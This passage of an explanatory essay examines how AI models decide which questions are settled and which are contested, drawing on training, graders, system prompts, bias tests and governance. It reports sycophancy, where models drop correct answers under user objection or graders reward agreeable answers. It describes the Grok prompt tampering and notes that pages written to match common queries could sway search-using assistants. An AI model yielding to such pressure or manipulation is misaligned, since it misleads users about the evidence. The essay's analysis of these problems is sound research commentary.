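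Neither document establishes who decides which information is reliable. The order also sorts some questions itself, listing "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts it associates with ideological dogma. Whether people have biases they aren't aware of is largely a factual question, and psychologists disagree about how well the usual test for such biases predicts behaviour. A vendor whose contract depends on avoiding dogma could still worry about a model that reports this dispute accurately.

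A vendor could face a sharper conflict when selling a chatbot to a health agency. The condition about truth supports saying that vaccines don't cause autism, but the CDC's website now calls that statement unsupported. The vendor would have to choose whether the chatbot follows the evidence or its customer's website.

### How a model learns where the line is

Developers can't write a rule for every question, so a model learns most of what it treats as settled during training. It first learns to predict enormous amounts of text, and it learns a claim more easily when the claim appears often and in many kinds of writing. It also learns that medical journals and conspiracy forums make different claims, so it doesn't simply adopt the most common claim. But how often people write something still affects what the model learns, whether or not they have good reasons for it.

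Developers then have people or other models grade sample answers, and train the model towards the ones with high grades. Graders reward balance on questions they think are open and plain answers on questions they think are settled, so their view of which questions are open shapes how the model answers. Graders also make mistakes. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that both people and grading models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user to a correct one. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* found that models were less neutral as judges than as writers, so a grading model may not apply the standard its developer expects.

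Anthropic has also trained Claude on short descriptions of the character it wants Claude to have. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) quotes several. In one, the model avoids strong partisan stances on issues "where I believe reasonable people can disagree". That is close to the epistemic criterion, but it leaves the model to decide which issues qualify. Another names abortion rights, gun control and immigration as subjects on which the model should offer information or different perspectives without taking sides.

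Sorting by subject is risky because a contested subject can contain settled questions. A model that has learned to be cautious about immigration because people disagree about whether to restrict it may also hedge on how many people a government admitted last year, even though that question usually has an answer. Anthropic separately tells Claude to be accurate on any topic, which should reduce the problem.

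A developer can change how a deployed model sorts questions by editing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation begins. Businesses that build products on the model can add their own instructions. In one of OpenAI's examples, a business tells the model to oppose affirmative action, and the person using the product may not know about the instruction. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI promises never to use system messages to deliberately compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT.

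A faulty prompt can also make an assistant present a settled question as contested, which may have happened with xAI's model Grok in May 2025. In answer to a question about the Holocaust, Grok expressed scepticism that the Nazis had killed six million Jews. That week, xAI admitted that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, after the model kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A later post from Grok attributed the Holocaust answer to the same change, though a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence. xAI responded by publishing its prompts.

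When an assistant searches the web, its answer also depends on which pages it finds and relies on. Alexander Wan, Eric Wallace and Dan Klein (2024) gave models conflicting web pages on questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. The models' answers depended heavily on how closely a page matched the question and little on features that people find important, such as scientific references. Someone who wants to make a settled question look open could therefore write pages that match the exact wording of common questions.

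In *MillStone* (2025), Harold Triedman and Vitaly Shmatikov tested how nine leading models responded to arguments for opposite sides of controversial issues. The models were generally open to both sides but differed in which arguments changed their positions, and a source that looked authoritative could easily do so. This openness is a virtue on contested questions, but it would let a single impressive document outweigh decades of research on a settled one.

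### Lists of contested topics

To test whether a model is even-handed, researchers first need a list of topics on which it ought to be. They have compiled such lists in several ways:

| List | How a topic gets on it |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia's list of controversial issues | Editors repeatedly reverse each other's changes |
| Wan and colleagues' questions | Web pages argue for both "yes" and "no" |
| *IssueBench* (2025) | People raised the issue in real conversations with chatbots |
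| OpenAI's political bias test (2025) | The issue is on party agendas or is culturally prominent |

The first three lists use forms of the behavioural criterion, in which a topic qualifies because people argue about it or bring it up. OpenAI's test, which had about 500 questions on 100 topics, is closer to Hess and McAvoy's "politically authentic" criterion. None of the four requires good reasons on both sides, so a settled question can get onto any of these lists if enough people dispute it. Leaving out that requirement is understandable, because counting reversed edits takes much less work than judging arguments.

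Other datasets mix contested questions with questions that are hard to answer for other reasons. Hwaran Lee and colleagues (2023) built a Korean dataset of sensitive questions from news headlines and divided them into contentious, ethical and predictive questions. A question about who will win the next election is predictive, because nobody knows the answer yet. A model that learned to respond to all three groups with the same caution would not distinguish questions whose answers are unknown from questions people disagree about.

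Anthropic's 2025 test used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mainly from US politics. Each pair contained the same kind of request from opposing political perspectives, such as a persuasive essay for each side. The requests covered nine kinds of task, including essays, stories, jokes and questions about what research supports a view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded whether the two answers were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence.

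| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Newer models have since replaced all of these. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison wasn't quite equal, because system prompts can appreciably change the result, and the Claude models, Grok and Llama ran with theirs while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any.

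The larger difficulty is that the test would reward false balance on settled questions, where the evidence for the two sides isn't equal. Suppose 15 of the 150 topics had been settled questions of fact. A model that made both sides look equally well supported could score 100%, while a model that described the evidence accurately could lose every pair on those 15 topics and score 90%. The test works well for questions such as how much to tax the wealthy, provided that someone has already removed the settled ones.

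Anthropic measured how often models mention opposing views. Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 46% of its answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. A reader can't tell which model did better without knowing which answers included opposing views, because mentioning them is useful in an essay on rent control but misleading in one on whether the Holocaust happened.

Anthropic checked its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, against other models. On even-handedness, it agreed with GPT-5 about 92% of the time and with Claude Opus 4.1 about 94% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. Because most answers passed, much of this agreement could be due to chance. Two graders that each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree on 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82). Grading models may also share mistakes because they learned from similar material, so their agreement shows that the grading is consistent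 but not that it is correct.

Different tests can also produce different results for the same model. Meta reported in April 2025 that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of prompts on debated political and social topics. Anthropic measured a refusal rate of 9% in its own test. Both figures can be accurate because the companies chose different topics and tasks.

### Evidence of missorting

A simpler check is to ask a model a question with a known answer and then object to its reply. Aaron Fanous and colleagues (2025) did this with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, using maths and medical questions. In about 15% of cases the model switched from a right answer to a wrong one, and in about 44% it switched from wrong to right. Objections that included a citation caused the most switches from right to wrong.

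A model should reconsider when someone objects, and the 44% figure shows that this often helps. But if it drops a correct answer only because the user disagrees, it is treating one person's disagreement as enough to meet the behavioural criterion. Newer models may be better at resisting this pressure. Developers can test this with objections that contain no new evidence, which should rarely change a reliable model's answer.

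Errors on political questions are harder to measure because these questions often have no answer key. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as leaning left. Both Republicans and Democrats perceived this slant. Asking the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant.

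This is good evidence that the models failed to sound neutral to their users. It is weaker evidence that they sorted questions wrongly, because an accurate answer can also seem slanted. If one party is more often wrong about climate change, a correct answer will seem to favour the other. A better study would separate the factual claims in each answer from the value judgements, check the claims against the evidence, and ask readers about slant only in the judgements.

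### When the training data is out of date

Questions open and close after a model's training data ends. The data for a model trained before October 2026 would include hundreds of papers that treat the Exponential Time Hypothesis as probably true, and none reporting that an algorithm had refuted it. The model would also describe the Riemann hypothesis as unproved. It would be wrong about both, although its answers would have been reasonable a few months earlier.

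Jeffrey Cheng and colleagues (2024) found that models' knowledge of a subject was often older than their stated cut-off date suggested, partly because new collections of web pages contain many old ones. When an accepted answer is reversed, pages giving the old answer may also outnumber those giving the new one for years. Suppose 5,000 pages give some medical advice and 100 later ones withdraw it. The training data of a model that uses all of them contains the old advice fifty times as often as the correction, even though the later pages are right.

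Searching the web helps, but an assistant that is confident in an outdated answer may not search. In a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists assessed about 3,000 answers that four assistants gave to questions about the news. One in five had major problems with accuracy, a category that included outdated information. Some answers still named Francis as the pope after his death.

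A rule to prefer the newest source would cause a different error. The CDC's current page on vaccines and autism is newer than most of the studies it criticises, so a model following that rule would abandon a well-supported answer. An assistant should look for new evidence, such as a trial or a proof, which a new page may not contain.

### Who gets to draw the line

Critics object that these rules let a few companies decide which questions more than a billion people will be told are settled. OpenAI accepts that these choices depend on values and that greater intelligence alone can't make them. Its main defence is that people can at least criticise written rules. If a model were told only to be helpful and safe, the public couldn't tell whether a strange answer was a mistake or what the company wanted.

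Anyone at OpenAI can propose changes to the Model Spec, and the company collects comments from the public. Staff from across the company contribute, including people in legal and communications, and a group of contributors approves the final text. The legal and communications teams have good reasons to be involved, but part of their job is to protect OpenAI, which adds to the pressure to hedge when a plain answer would anger customers.

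Publishing the rules doesn't reveal how a model applies them. Users can read that OpenAI's models should answer factual questions plainly, but they can't look up which questions OpenAI considers settled. Anthropic has gone further in one respect by releasing the prompts from its even-handedness test, so outsiders can see which topics it expected to have two sides. Developers could also publish samples of questions they treat as settled, with reasons. Critics could then challenge a single classification without proving that the whole model is biased.

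Being able to switch to a competitor is also less reassuring if a second assistant may repeat the first one's mistake, which can happen because developers train on much of the same text. In *IssueBench*, Paul Röttger and colleagues used 2.49 million prompts on 212 political issues and found strikingly similar biases across the models they tested.

Some people would rather have an elected government set the limits. The American order is fairly narrow, because it covers only what agencies buy, and a developer could sell them a separate version. China goes much further. A Chinese technical document from 2024 tells developers to keep a list of at least 500 questions that their models should refuse to answer, and to check that they refuse at least 95% of them. It also requires a list of at least 500 questions that models should normally answer, on subjects such as Chinese history and culture,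 and models may refuse no more than 5% of them.

An elected government has more right than a company to decide what public agencies spend, and voters can remove it, but winning an election doesn't make it a better judge of evidence. Customers can leave a company that gets a question wrong for a rival that gets it right, unless a government has imposed the same mistake on every developer.
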